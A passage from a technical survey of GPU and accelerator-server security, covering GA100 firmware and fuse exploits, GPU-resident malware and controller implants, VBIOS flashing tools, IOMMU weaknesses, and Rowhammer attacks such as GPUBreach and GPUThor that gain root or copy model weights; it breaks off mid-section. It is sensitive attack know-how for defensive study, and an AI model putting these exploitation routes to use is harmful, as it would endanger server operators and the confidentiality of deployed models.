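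The results on the 8 GB card also suggest that the limits had two layers. Software alone reached 64 GB, while Kate's method reached 80 GB on most cards. According to SecurityLab, software also could not raise the PCIe link above its second generation, while Kate restored the fourth. For the 10 GB card, the sources disagree on how much memory can be unlocked. KOCPC reports that Pry's team reached 80 GB and confirmed it by writing different data to every address and reading it back. Kate puts the card's total at about 40 GB. Some batches may contain more memory than others.

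This matters beyond mining cards because NVIDIA also uses fuses for security features. If the chip has override registers for those fuses too, an attacker with heavy-secure privileges could change a security setting without blowing a fuse.

### Who could use these attacks

To exploit the software flaw, an attacker must load the vulnerable program onto the GPU and control the data it receives. A host administrator, or malware with the same privileges, can do both. KOCPC also mentions malicious tenants. A tenant who rents a whole GPU runs their own driver and can probably attempt the attack, but a tenant with a virtual GPU normally cannot load Falcon firmware and would need another bug first.

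Outside confidential computing, a host administrator can already read the GPU's memory, so heavy-secure access would mainly help them avoid detection. A tenant gains more, because control of the GPU's firmware could affect things the tenant's virtual machine is not supposed to reach, including the next customer's session.

Pry's changes are a concern for the GPU's next customer because they are hard to clear. The override values are in a part of the chip that stays powered during an ordinary reset, and KOCPC reports that neither a functional reset nor a driver reinstallation removes them. A cloud provider that only resets a GPU between customers could pass on altered settings. It is less clear whether the values survive a complete power-off. Registers normally lose their contents without power, but KOCPC also says that an owner needs to run the process only once. In either case, only altered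 values persist, and they are much less useful to an attacker than persistent malicious code would be.

The voltage glitch requires physical access to the card, so a remote attacker or an ordinary tenant can't use it. Someone who handles cards in a warehouse or repair shop could, if they can spend up to two days on each one. The result is permanent because a blown fuse survives power cycles, reinstallation and a new VBIOS. The attacker could also remove the extra wiring afterward.

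Kate told NVIDIA's product security team about the glitch before publishing. She decided to publish after another researcher independently found the same vulnerability. NVIDIA can fix the software flaw by releasing a corrected loader, but a GPU stays exposed until its fuses block the old one. Because the glitch is a weakness in the chip itself, an update probably can't fix the GA100s that customers already own, though NVIDIA can correct it in future designs.

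### Production A100s and newer GPUs

Production A100s probably share both flaws, although the researchers demonstrated their attacks on mining cards. Kate locates the glitch vulnerability in the GA100 die, which both products use. The software flaw affects an A100 only if the card accepts the vulnerable loader, which it most likely does unless NVIDIA has set a higher minimum version in its fuses.

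Similar unlocks have since appeared for consumer cards. *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Linux kernel module that runs before NVIDIA's driver, changes two registers that limit arithmetic speed, and resets the card. The higher speed remains after the normal driver takes over. On an RTX 3090 Ti, the module's developer measured a rise from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS in one number format. Other developers adapted the module for the RTX 20 and 40 series.

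Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* calls this a firmware exploit, but it isn't clear whether the exploit relies on Pry's bug. The three generations, Turing, Ampere and Ada, all start the GSP through SEC2, which would fit a shared flaw in Booter. Such a flaw would also explain why the list stops before Blackwell, though developers may just not have extended the exploit to Blackwell yet.

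The danger to Hopper and Blackwell is so far theoretical. KOCPC points out that confidential computing on these GPUs depends on privileged firmware, so a similar bug in that firmware could let the host bypass the protection. The A100 attack probably doesn't work on Hopper, where the FSP starts the GSP without Booter. But the newer firmware also processes data from the host, so it could contain a similar bug.

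NVIDIA has made such a mistake harder to exploit. The protections in its RISC-V controllers include control-flow integrity, memory tagging and defenses against glitches, according to a summary of the company's Black Hat talk. Control-flow integrity is designed to stop a program from jumping to an address that an attacker has written, which was the decisive step in Pry's attack. Memory tagging can catch a write that runs past the end of a buffer, but it would have caught this one only if the hardware also checks tags on writes by the DMA engine, which did the copying. Similarly, a SPARK proof can rule out an oversized DMA copy only if the programmer has described the transfer to the proof tool as a write to memory.

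It is harder to judge how well the newer chips would resist Kate's attack, because she disturbed the fuse controller, which glitch protections inside a processor core would not necessarily cover. The design rule she proposes would help even if a glitch succeeded, but NVIDIA has to include it in the chip's design before manufacture.

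## Malware on the GPU and altered video BIOS images

The researchers who unlocked the GA100 wanted a faster card, but others have studied GPUs as a place to hide malware. "GPU malware" can mean three things: ordinary malware that runs a program on the GPU or keeps code in its memory, malicious code on the GPU's internal controllers, or an altered VBIOS in the card's flash. Most publicized examples are the first kind, which doesn't alter firmware and is much easier to remove.

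### Ordinary malware that uses the GPU

Any program on the host can run code on the GPU's main cores without administrator rights. It sends the code to the driver, usually through NVIDIA's CUDA or through OpenCL, an open standard that works across manufacturers. Antivirus software scans for malicious CPU code and mostly doesn't check GPU code or memory, so malware can hide part of its work there.

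*You Can Type, but You Can't Hide* (Ladakis, Koromilas et al., 2013) describes a GPU program that records keystrokes. On Linux, the keyboard driver puts each keypress in an eight-byte buffer in host memory. A GPU can read host memory by DMA, but its driver normally lets a program share only that program's own memory. The attack gets around this with a kernel module, which requires administrator rights to load. The module searches memory for the buffer, then edits the memory map of an ordinary helper program so that the buffer appears to belong to it. The helper shares the page containing the buffer with the GPU and then gives up its own access. The GPU can still read the buffer because it uses the physical address.

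From then on, the helper only had to start a small GPU program every 90 milliseconds, which was often enough to catch each keypress because even a fast typist holds a key down for about 100 milliseconds. This took about 0.1 percent of the CPU's time. The GPU kept the keypresses in its own memory and could search megabytes of them for credit card numbers in under a millisecond.

The keylogger does not survive a reboot. The buffer moves to a new address each time the computer starts, so the attacker needs administrator rights again to find it. The helper also has to keep running, although at less than 4 KB it is small enough to hide inside another program.

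In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for a permanent helper by patching NVIDIA's driver in the host's memory so that a particular sequence of failed requests opened a backdoor. Any unprivileged program that sent this sequence could then give a GPU program access to any page of host memory. A restart removes the patch, and a tool that checks the kernel's code might detect it before then.

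In 2015, a group calling itself Team Jellyfish published two proofs of concept. Jellyfish is a Linux rootkit, a program that hides malware from the computer's owner, and Demon is a keylogger modeled on the 2013 work. According to SecurityWeek's *PoC Linux Rootkit Uses GPU to Evade Detection*, Jellyfish needed OpenCL drivers on the host and made other programs load its library, while Demon injected code into them. The developers called their work unfinished and buggy in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *GPU-based malware is real, say developers of PoC rootkit and keylogger*.

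Team Jellyfish said that the malicious code stayed in GPU memory even after the computer shut down. That claim is almost certainly too strong, because GPU memory needs power to keep its contents. Intel Security examined the weaker claim that the code survives a warm reboot, in which the power stays on. It found that the code did remain in the GPU but could not run until a program on the host restarted it (SecurityWeek, 2015). An attacker would therefore have to leave something on the host's disk, where an ordinary scan could find it. Demon presumably has the same limits as the keylogger it copies.

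In August 2021, a seller on a hacker forum advertised a tool that stored code in GPU memory and ran it there to avoid scans of main memory, according to SC Media's *Malware concealing tool in GPUs being sold*. The tool needed Windows and OpenCL 2.0 or later. TechSpot (2021) reports that the seller had tested it on AMD and NVIDIA cards and on Intel's integrated graphics. About two weeks later, the seller announced a sale. The price was not disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cyberhack Hides Malicious Code in Your Graphics Card's VRAM*. Few details became public, so it is hard to judge how much of the malware ran on the GPU. Code stored only in GPU memory would not survive a power cycle, and after a warm reboot it would probably need a host program to start it, as Jellyfish did.

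### Malicious code on an NVIDIA controller

Zhu and colleagues also changed the code on one of the GPU's Falcon controllers, the one that switches the GPU between programs. They used a Tesla C2075, a data-center card from before NVIDIA required signatures on this code, and modified the version of the code that came with an open-source driver.

To install the altered code, an attacker must briefly load a kernel module and then reload the GPU driver. After that, an ordinary user account is enough to trigger the attack. The Falcon regularly checks five places in GPU memory for a secret string. The attacker runs a normal GPU program that fills 3 GB with copies of the string, so the Falcon is very likely to find one. It then uses DMA to change the host's record of a running command shell's privileges, which gives the attacker administrator rights. The trigger worked in all ten trials.

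The attack code took up 4 KB, compared with 3 KB for the original code, and fitted easily into the controller's 16 KB. Speed was a bigger problem because the Falcon ran at only 270 MHz. If the added work took too long, the frame rate dropped or the GPU locked up. The team split the work into short pieces until a 3D test program ran as fast as before.

The complete attack worked only with the open-source driver. With NVIDIA's own controller code, the team confirmed that it could insert simple instructions but did not build the rest. The attack also required the GPU to have unrestricted access to host memory, which an IOMMU can prevent unless the attacker bypasses it. Because the driver reloads the controller's code whenever it initializes the GPU, the malicious version does not survive a reboot unless the attacker also changes something on the host.

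NVIDIA made this kind of attack much harder with its Maxwell generation in 2014 by requiring signatures on Falcon code and blocking changes to it after loading. Unsigned code could still run, but without some hardware features. On Pascal, the next generation, most but not all Falcons denied unsigned code access to physical memory. Zhu and colleagues expected these changes to complicate or stop their attack but did not test it on the newer cards.

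An attacker now generally needs a bug in a signed program, like the one Pry's team exploited on the GA100. An attacker who exploits one might be even harder to detect. On the older card, the host could read the Falcon's memory through a register, although Zhu and colleagues knew of no security tool that did so. Heavy-secure mode blocks that access, which protects NVIDIA's code but would also hide any malicious code that got in.

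### Mole and the unsigned firmware in Arm's GPUs

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, have a similar controller for scheduling work. The host's driver loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary file when the GPU starts. Lu, Deng and colleagues showed in *MOLE* (2025) that the controller runs altered firmware because nothing checks it.

They used this to defeat trusted execution environments, which are meant to protect data even from the operating system. Several research designs for Mali keep data encrypted while the untrusted driver handles it, then decrypt it in memory that the host cannot read. But the GPU has to read that memory, and the controller can too. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can load altered firmware, wait for the data to be decrypted and have the controller copy it. In three tests, the team successfully made the controller write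 a test value to ordinary memory, then write one to protected memory, and finally run malicious code whenever a program submitted a task.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that this theft can run at more than 40 MB per second and that an attacker can also change an AI model's results. At 40 MB per second, copying a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, or about 14 GB, would take about six minutes. An altered firmware file left on disk will survive a reboot, but a file check can find it and reinstalling the host removes it.

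Hasan's proposed defense, FAARM, would require the driver to pass the firmware to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU. The monitor would check the manufacturer's signature and the version number, load the firmware and lock the memory to prevent later changes. Over 100 runs, checking the firmware took an average of 1.34 milliseconds and locking the memory took another 0.22. Hasan compares this with a GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds.

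These measurements are weak evidence because Hasan did not use a Mali GPU. He simulated the secure monitor in Google Colab, an online programming service, and kept the version number in an ordinary file. FAARM blocked every altered or outdated image in the simulation, which tests the logic but not whether real hardware can enforce it. The published procedure also accepts only firmware newer than the last version it accepted, which appears to be a mistake because it would reject the same firmware the next time the GPU started. Accepting an equal version would fix this.

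Lu and colleagues point out that moving all the code that handles Mali firmware into the trusted part of the protection systems they attacked would add many places for bugs. That code comes to about 60,000 lines, while the systems have about 5,000 lines of trusted code. FAARM moves only the checking, loading and locking, which should need far less code, but nobody will know how much it needs until someone builds it for a real GPU.

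Mole does not apply directly to accelerator servers because both NVIDIA and AMD check their GPU firmware. But a signature check alone would not stop every attack of this kind. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* describes a flaw in which GPU firmware uses a pointer (a stored memory address) from memory that the ordinary kernel controls. An attacker who controls the kernel can change the pointer and corrupt the firmware's data without changing its code.

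### What the 2023 VBIOS tools could do

A VBIOS image persists in the card's flash, and hobbyists used to edit it freely to change clock speeds and voltages. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) explains that this largely ended when Maxwell began requiring signatures. It also describes Falcon as new in that generation, but the older card that Zhu and colleagues attacked already had Falcon controllers.

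In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released OMGVflash and NVflashk, lightly modified copies of NVIDIA's flashing program, NVFlash, that disable its checks. Their most widely useful feature was cross-flashing, or installing a genuine image made for another manufacturer's version of the card. This worked even on the RTX 4090, then one of NVIDIA's newest cards. Some later RTX 4090s were limited to 1.07 volts, and owners could raise this to the 1.1 volts allowed on earlier ones by cross-flashing. The image's signature remains valid after cross-flashing because the image is unchanged.

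TechPowerUp reports that the tools could also install edited images, but only on cards up to the RTX 20 series. All of its examples change settings such as power limits, voltages and fan speeds. This makes sense if the GPU checks the programs in the VBIOS at start-up but not every table of settings, as the later GA102 appears to do.

Neither tool seems to get altered controller code past the boot ROM, so neither is a ready-made way to install a firmware implant. An attacker with administrator rights could still use them to install an image that makes a card overheat or crash, or perhaps an older signed image with a known flaw. However, the tools are for GeForce consumer cards, and on data-center boards where an external security chip controls updates to the flash, a modified program on the host cannot simply skip the check.

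### What the host can detect

Security software has a good chance of finding ordinary malware that uses the GPU. Intel Security pointed out that such malware needs a program on the CPU to start it and kernel privileges to give the GPU access to protected host memory. Existing products watch for both. If the malware deletes its host program to hide, Windows treats the remaining GPU code as stuck and resets the card. An attacker can change the setting that controls this reset, but the change is suspicious too.

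These clues are less reliable on a Linux server, which lacks Windows's reset mechanism and may run GPU jobs for days. *The impact of GPU-assisted malware on memory forensics*, a 2015 case study of Intel's integrated GPUs, describes further ways to hide from investigators. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier researchers had run code on these GPUs without a host process. Monitoring memory traffic can reveal malware that searches large amounts of host memory, but Ladakis and colleagues doubted it would catch a program that reads eight bytes at a time.

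Code on a controller is much harder to find. Zhu and colleagues searched the GPU address ranges visible to the CPU and ran the only GPU memory dump tool they could find, but neither method revealed their altered code. The host can check firmware files on disk before the driver loads them, which would catch Mole if the altered file is still there, but it generally cannot inspect the copy already running.

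The host can read a VBIOS image back and compare it with the manufacturer's copy. OMGVflash, NVflashk and the common Windows tool GPU-Z can all save an image from a GeForce card. The comparison would reveal an edited image or a genuine one from the wrong card. But the data normally comes through the GPU, so a compromised controller might be able to return a clean copy. Reading the flash chip with an external programmer avoids this problem but requires taking the server out of service.

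### Whether attackers have used GPU firmware implants

No public report has confirmed a GPU firmware implant in a real attack. Criminals use GPUs in other ways, most often to mine cryptocurrency on infected computers. ThaiCERT's *GPUGate Malware Campaign Uses Google Ads and Fake GitHub Commits* (2025) describes malware that decrypts itself only if it detects a real GPU, which helps it evade analysis in virtual machines. The malware reached IT companies through advertisements for fake copies of GitHub Desktop, and it does not alter the GPU's firmware.

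Attackers can also exploit the GPU's driver to take over the host. *PhantomMap* found 15 ways to turn a limited memory bug into access to physical memory by exploiting weaknesses in Mali GPU drivers. These attacks need no special privileges or firmware changes.

Few investigators have the tools to examine a GPU's controllers, so the lack of confirmed implants is only weak evidence that none exist. But implants may still be rare, because an attacker with the kernel privileges needed to install one can hide in places that are much easier to program.

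## Device access to host memory and the limits of the IOMMU

The IOMMU can block malicious firmware in a GPU or network card from accessing most of the host's memory, but hardware makers often advise customers to run GPU servers with this protection off because it slows transfers. Researchers have also found several ways to bypass it when it is on.

### How the IOMMU handles one write

Before a network card receives a packet, its driver sets aside a buffer in host memory and asks the operating system to give the card access to it. The operating system chooses a device address for the card to use and records the matching physical address in a page table. This is a lookup table that maps memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, usually 4 KB each.

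When the packet arrives, the write takes four steps:

1. The card sends a PCIe write request with its own identifier, the device address and the data. The identifier is a 16-bit number based on the card's position on the bus, and each virtual function has its own.
2. The IOMMU uses the identifier to find the page tables for that card. Two cards can therefore use the same device address and reach different memory.
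3. The IOMMU looks up the device address. The last 12 bits give the position within a 4 KB page and stay the same. The other bits lead to an entry that gives the physical page and the card's permission to read it, write it or both.
4. If the entry allows writing, the IOMMU passes the data on to the physical address. Otherwise it blocks the request and reports a fault.

A full lookup can take several memory reads, so the IOMMU caches recent results. Once the packet is in memory, the operating system removes the entry from the page table. It also has to make the IOMMU discard the cached copy, a step called invalidation. Until the copy is discarded, the card may still be able to write to the page.

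The card supplies its own identifier, so compromised firmware might send a false one. Many PCIe switches can reject a request whose identifier doesn't belong to the part of the bus it came from. This check is one of the Access Control Services (ACS), a set of switch features that mostly control traffic between devices.

When a hypervisor assigns a card to a virtual machine, it typically gives the card access to all of that machine's memory for as long as the machine runs. The IOMMU then keeps a compromised card from accessing the memory of the hypervisor and other tenants, but does little to protect the virtual machine that uses the card.

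### Speed against protection

Linux administrators can choose between four settings for devices that the host itself uses.

| Setting | Host memory the device can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Off | All of it | None |
| Pass-through | All of it | Very little |
| Deferred invalidation | Open pages and some recently closed ones | Page-table updates for each transfer |
| Strict | Open pages only | The same updates, plus a wait for each invalidation |

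In pass-through mode, the IOMMU is on but lets the host's devices use physical addresses directly. It still checks interrupts, and the hypervisor can use it to confine devices assigned to virtual machines. On a server without virtual machines, though, pass-through mode protects against DMA no better than switching the IOMMU off.

The Linux kernel's build options default to deferred invalidation on Intel and AMD systems and to strict mode on others. GPU vendors often recommend pass-through, which is weaker. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* recommends it for Instinct accelerators, partly for compatibility with other vendors' drivers. NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems*, written for its Triton software for serving AI models, recommends it on multi-GPU servers without a hypervisor, because direct copying between GPUs over PCIe isn't supported there with the IOMMU fully on.

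NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, which covers NCCL, the library that many AI programs use to move data between GPUs, goes further. On servers without a hypervisor, the IOMMU can route traffic between devices through the CPU, which slows it down considerably or makes the program hang. NVIDIA recommends disabling ACS, and on some systems that means turning off the IOMMU in the BIOS. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, similarly recommends pass-through for any host with a network card of 100 Gb/s or more, which covers practically every current AI server.

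NVIDIA's security advice conflicts with the performance guides. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computers for research, summarizes an August 2026 notice in which NVIDIA tells customers to enable IOMMU isolation and verify it. An administrator who has followed the performance guides could easily assume that isolation is enabled because the IOMMU is on, but they would also have to check its mode.

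Cloud providers that rent out virtual machines are in a better position because they need the IOMMU and ACS to assign devices safely. Deferred invalidation is also less of a concern for them because VFIO, the part of Linux that assigns devices to virtual machines, always uses strict mode, according to a kernel patch archived by Linaro.

None of these settings protects against an attacker who has controlled the host's kernel, even briefly. Zhu and colleagues, whose altered Falcon code needed unrestricted access to host memory, found in 2017 that they could bypass the IOMMU under certain circumstances. Their attacker starts with kernel privileges and can therefore edit the IOMMU's page tables, which are ordinary data in host memory. Such an attacker could also add an entry, let the IOMMU cache it, and then delete it from the tables without invalidating the cached copy. Inspecting the page tables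 would reveal nothing wrong, but the device would keep its access as long as the cached copy lasted.

### Other data on the same page

The IOMMU grants access to whole pages, but drivers often need to share less than a page. If a driver maps a 2 KB packet buffer on a 4 KB page, the network card can also write to the other 2 KB, including any kernel data there. If the buffer starts 3 KB into the page, it extends into the next one, and the operating system has to map both. The card can then reach 8 KB, of which 6 KB is outside the buffer.

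The rest of the page may hold another packet buffer. The operating system maps each buffer separately, at its own device address, so the card can access the page until it has finished with both. The page may also hold a callback pointer, the address of a function that the kernel will call later. A card that overwrites this pointer can control what the kernel runs.

*Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious device can take over an ordinary computer even when the IOMMU is on. The team built a device from a programmable chip that imitated a common Intel network card well enough for the operating system to load the card's usual driver. On macOS, which had the IOMMU on, the kernel kept a callback pointer beside its network buffers. The device changed the pointer and opened a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer. Apple fixed that flaw,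 but the team also found kernel data exposed to devices on other operating systems.

Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same problem throughout Linux in *Characterizing, Exploiting, and Detecting DMA Code Injection Vulnerabilities in the Presence of an IOMMU*. They found that 72 percent of device drivers expose callback pointers. Filling the page with packet data would not necessarily help, because the end of a packet's buffer holds some of Linux's own records about the packet, including a pointer that can lead to a callback.

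To exploit an exposed pointer, a device must also know the kernel address of some memory whose contents it controls, and it must change the pointer before the kernel uses it. Earlier attacks relied on finding everything they needed on one page. Markuze and colleagues showed that a device can collect the missing information in stages from the kernel's normal behavior, for example by reading kernel addresses that happen to be on pages it can read. Removing one convenient pointer from the kernel may therefore not stop the attack.

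*True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) proposes a fairly simple defense in which the device has permanent access to a fixed set of buffers that only ever hold device data. The kernel copies data between these buffers and its own memory. No other data shares the buffers' pages, and the kernel never has to invalidate their IOMMU entries. The team found that copying often adds less overhead than updating and invalidating IOMMU entries for every packet.

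Linux now copies data in a similar way for devices it considers untrusted, mainly those on external ports such as Thunderbolt. A network card or GPU inside a server normally counts as trusted and doesn't get this protection. This policy made sense when the concern was a stranger plugging something into a laptop, but it doesn't help much against a server's own card running bad firmware.

### Permissions that outlast the transfer

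In strict mode, the operating system waits for each invalidation to finish before it reuses the memory. A fast network card can need many invalidations each second, so the waiting adds up. With deferred invalidation, the operating system batches the invalidations and releases the memory before carrying them out.

The kernel may already be using the page for something else. According to the patch text that Linaro archived, an untrusted device can access reused memory in this mode. On Linux the delay is typically at most about 10 milliseconds, but a 400 Gb/s network card can transfer 500 MB in that time. The delay exposes only pages whose old entries are still in the IOMMU's cache, but compromised firmware could keep using an entry to make the IOMMU less likely to drop it.

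Deferred invalidation also makes the page-sharing problem worse. In strict mode, the kernel can revoke the card's access to a page and then safely write a callback pointer there. With deferred invalidation, the card may keep its access for a few milliseconds, which may be long enough for an attack that changes the pointer after the kernel has written it.

Strict mode removes this delay but is slower. It does not protect the other data on a page during a transfer.

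### Devices that translate their own addresses

Looking up every address in the IOMMU can slow a fast device, so PCIe includes Address Translation Services (ATS). A device with ATS requests a translation from the IOMMU once and caches it. It then sends memory requests that contain the physical address and are marked as translated. The IOMMU generally lets these through without checking the page tables again.

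Address Translation Services (ATS) works as long as the device uses only addresses that the IOMMU gave it. Compromised firmware that can build its own requests could mark any physical address as translated, and neither correct page tables nor strict mode would help. Thunderclap found that a device could bypass the IOMMU on Linux in this way. Intel's developers responded with a change that stops Linux from enabling ATS on untrusted external devices, but it doesn't cover cards inside a server.

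ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's network cards, but turning it on can make transfers from inside a virtual machine much faster. In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, Yan measured transfers between an H100 and a ConnectX-7 network card on the same PCIe switch. Inside a virtual machine, they ran at about 85 Gb/s without ATS and about 390 Gb/s with it, the same as on a server without virtual machines. NVIDIA tells operators who run virtual machines on its HGX H200 servers to enable ATS on the network cards for the best performance. It also tells them to disable translation blocking, an ACS feature that makes a switch reject requests marked as translated, because ATS can't work with it.

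A provider that follows this advice depends on the network card's firmware to keep tenants apart. This weakens the IOMMU's protection, although an attacker would first have to take over the part of the card that generates PCIe requests. A tenant who only sends ordinary commands to a virtual function can't forge a translated address. Confidential virtual machines can use TDISP to check a device before accepting it, but firmware that passes the check could still contain a bug.

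### GPUBreach and data that the driver doesn't check

Every driver has to let its device write to some of the host's memory, because the device reports results and errors there. The IOMMU allows these writes, so the driver has to check their contents.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also offer, to get a root shell on the host with the IOMMU on and without changing any firmware. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from the cells in neighboring rows and flips some of their bits.

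The attack targeted the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in GPU or host memory. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, usually far from any program's data. The team found that the driver puts new page tables among user data once their original area is full, and worked out how to fill that area using only about 1 GB of memory. They could then make the driver place a page table on a row with a known weak bit.

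Flipping the right bit in a page-table entry makes it point to a different page. The team arranged for that page to hold another of the program's page tables, so the program could edit its own page tables and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. With that access alone, the team copied a language model's weights from a running server.

Each entry also has a field that indicates whether the address is in GPU memory or host memory. By changing this field, the program made the GPU read and write host memory. With the IOMMU on, the program could reach only the memory that the driver had opened to the GPU, including the queue where the GSP puts messages for the driver. Without that restriction, it could have accessed the kernel's data directly.

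A message in this queue can take up several slots, and it contains the number of slots it uses. The driver copies the message into a buffer with room for 16 slots, but doesn't check that the number is 16 or lower. The team replaced a genuine message with one that was too long, so the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote pointers that the driver uses later. This let them write four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, which is enough to give a process root privileges. The GPU had to be reset afterward, but the host kept running normally.

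Here the host trusts a length from the GPU, which is the reverse of the mistake that Pry's team found on the GA100. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values written by the GPU without checking them, so fixing this one queue would not be enough. They recommend that the driver copy everything from the GPU into private memory and check it there, because a compromised GPU could otherwise change a value between the check and its use.

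For the attack to work, the team had to assume that the attacker already knew certain kernel addresses, which other published attacks can reveal, and that the GPU's error correction (ECC) was off. The second assumption is realistic for this card, because ECC takes up 6.25 percent of its memory and can slow it by up to 10 percent, and the team found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

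Two other Rowhammer attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host but needed the IOMMU to be off. GPUBreach needed an extra driver bug, so the IOMMU did make the attack harder. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000.

### GPUThor and error correction

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer had been to turn on ECC. On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Earlier attacks caused so few flips that two rarely fell close together.

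*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. Memory chips detect rows that a program reads too often and refresh the rows beside them, so an attacker also reads decoy rows to hide the attack rows, which are the ones read to cause flips. Earlier GPU attacks divided their reads evenly between attack rows and decoys. GPUThor reads the attack rows much more often, and spreads the reads so that the GPU doesn't merge them. With ECC off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best earlier attack caused 758 on the A6000.

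The team then turned on ECC on the A6000 and attacked four of its memory banks. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one three-bit error that it treated as a single flip. In trying to correct that error, ECC flipped a fourth bit, and the program kept running with the wrong data. The team used this error to get a root shell through the driver, as GPUBreach had, with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

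The 94 detected errors are harder to use. The GPU stops all programs about 10 milliseconds after such an error, and until then the attacker can still use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to get root with the IOMMU off, since the final steps take less than a millisecond. GPUBreach's longer route is difficult to fit into 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues say that Ubuntu systems commonly have the IOMMU off by default, whereas AMD says that Linux enables it by default. The default probably depends on the processor, the BIOS and how each distribution builds its kernel.

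The result against both protections therefore depends on one three-bit error on one card. Finding a usable error without triggering the GPU's repair mechanism took about four days, and the attack then took under two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack opened a root shell on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn it on. The A5000 might well be easier to attack, since with ECC off it produced two three-bit errors in four banks and the A6000 produced none.

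NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, according to OSG. This is good advice, because with both on, an attacker has to find one of the rare three-bit errors. NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors. An attacker who takes days to find a usable flip will probably cause many errors that ECC corrects and counts, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Data-center GPUs with HBM

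The four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory. Nobody has yet shown these attacks on NVIDIA's larger data-center GPUs, including the A100, H100 and B300, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *GPUHammer* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, reports no bit flips on an A100. GPUThor caused none on an A30, which has an older version of HBM, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-center cards with GDDR6.

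This doesn't prove HBM is safe. GPUThor tested only 1 GB on each of the additional GPUs, using patterns developed for other memory. Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a laboratory board in 2023, so the GPUs may be relying on defenses that a better pattern could get around. The HBM3 in newer GPUs has extra error correction inside the memory chips. Rowhammer attacks on CPUs have beaten similar protection in DDR5 memory, but that is only indirect evidence about HBM3.

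The driver's failure to check its input doesn't depend on the type of memory. Lin and colleagues repeated that part of GPUBreach on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080 by simulating the bit flips, and it worked across driver versions from 545 to 580. On a server with HBM, an attacker would need another way to control what the GPU writes. A bug in the GSP's firmware could give the attacker that control, because the GSP normally writes the messages that the driver fails to check.

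## How other devices reach GPU memory

The IOMMU protects the host's memory, but during training and inference the model weights sit in GPU memory. Software such as PyTorch and vLLM puts them in large contiguous blocks and, when serving a model, leaves them there for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that this layout is regular enough for an attacker to reconstruct the model from a raw copy of the memory. An attacker who controls another device that can read GPU memory therefore doesn't have to break into the serving software. Such a device can read the memory over PCIe or NVLink, or from another machine through a network card.

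### Peer-to-peer traffic over PCIe

A GPU makes its memory available to the rest of the server through one of its PCIe address ranges, its memory window. Both the CPU and other devices can use this window. If a network card writes to an address in the window, the PCIe switch above the card looks up which port leads to that address and forwards the write straight to the GPU. This is called peer-to-peer traffic. The write never reaches the CPU, where the IOMMU is, so nothing checks whether the host has given the card permission.

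Access Control Services (ACS) can close this gap. When ACS redirection is on, the switch sends every such request up to the root complex, the part of the CPU that connects to PCIe. The IOMMU checks the request there, and if the request passes, it travels back down through the same switch to the GPU. If the IOMMU is in pass-through mode, the request takes the same detour, but the GPU's memory gets little extra protection.

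The detour slows transfers because all the devices under a switch share its link to the CPU. In the forum thread *GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*, a user with a GPU and a BlueField-2 on the same switch could not get more than about 40 Gb/s between them until disabling ACS. That workstation had an unusually slow link to the CPU, so Yan's test of an H100 in a virtual machine is a better guide to servers.

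To avoid this detour, NVIDIA recommends disabling ACS on servers without a hypervisor. On some Broadcom switches, operators have to repeat this after each reboot. NVIDIA's command clears all of a switch's ACS settings, so the switch also stops checking that each device uses its own identifier.

This is a reasonable trade-off on a server with one tenant, because every device under the switch is used by that tenant. But it exposes the weights to each device's firmware. A compromised drive under the same switch could read the GPU's window even if the IOMMU were in strict mode. The GPU translates addresses in the window with its own page tables, so the drive could read only the memory that the GPU driver had mapped there. However, the GPU's registers are in another PCIe range, and a device that can write to them could probably change the mapping.

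The PCIe switch's own firmware also affects this traffic. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* tells operators to make sure the switch firmware allows peer-to-peer transfers, and to ask the server's manufacturer for a rebuilt version if it doesn't. An attacker who controlled that firmware could presumably ignore the ACS settings.

### A GPUDirect RDMA transfer, step by step

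Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write memory on another machine without either machine's CPU copying the data. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, so the data does not have to pass through host memory (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). AI clusters depend on it to move data between GPUs in different servers.

Suppose a GPU in server A sends data to a GPU in server B:

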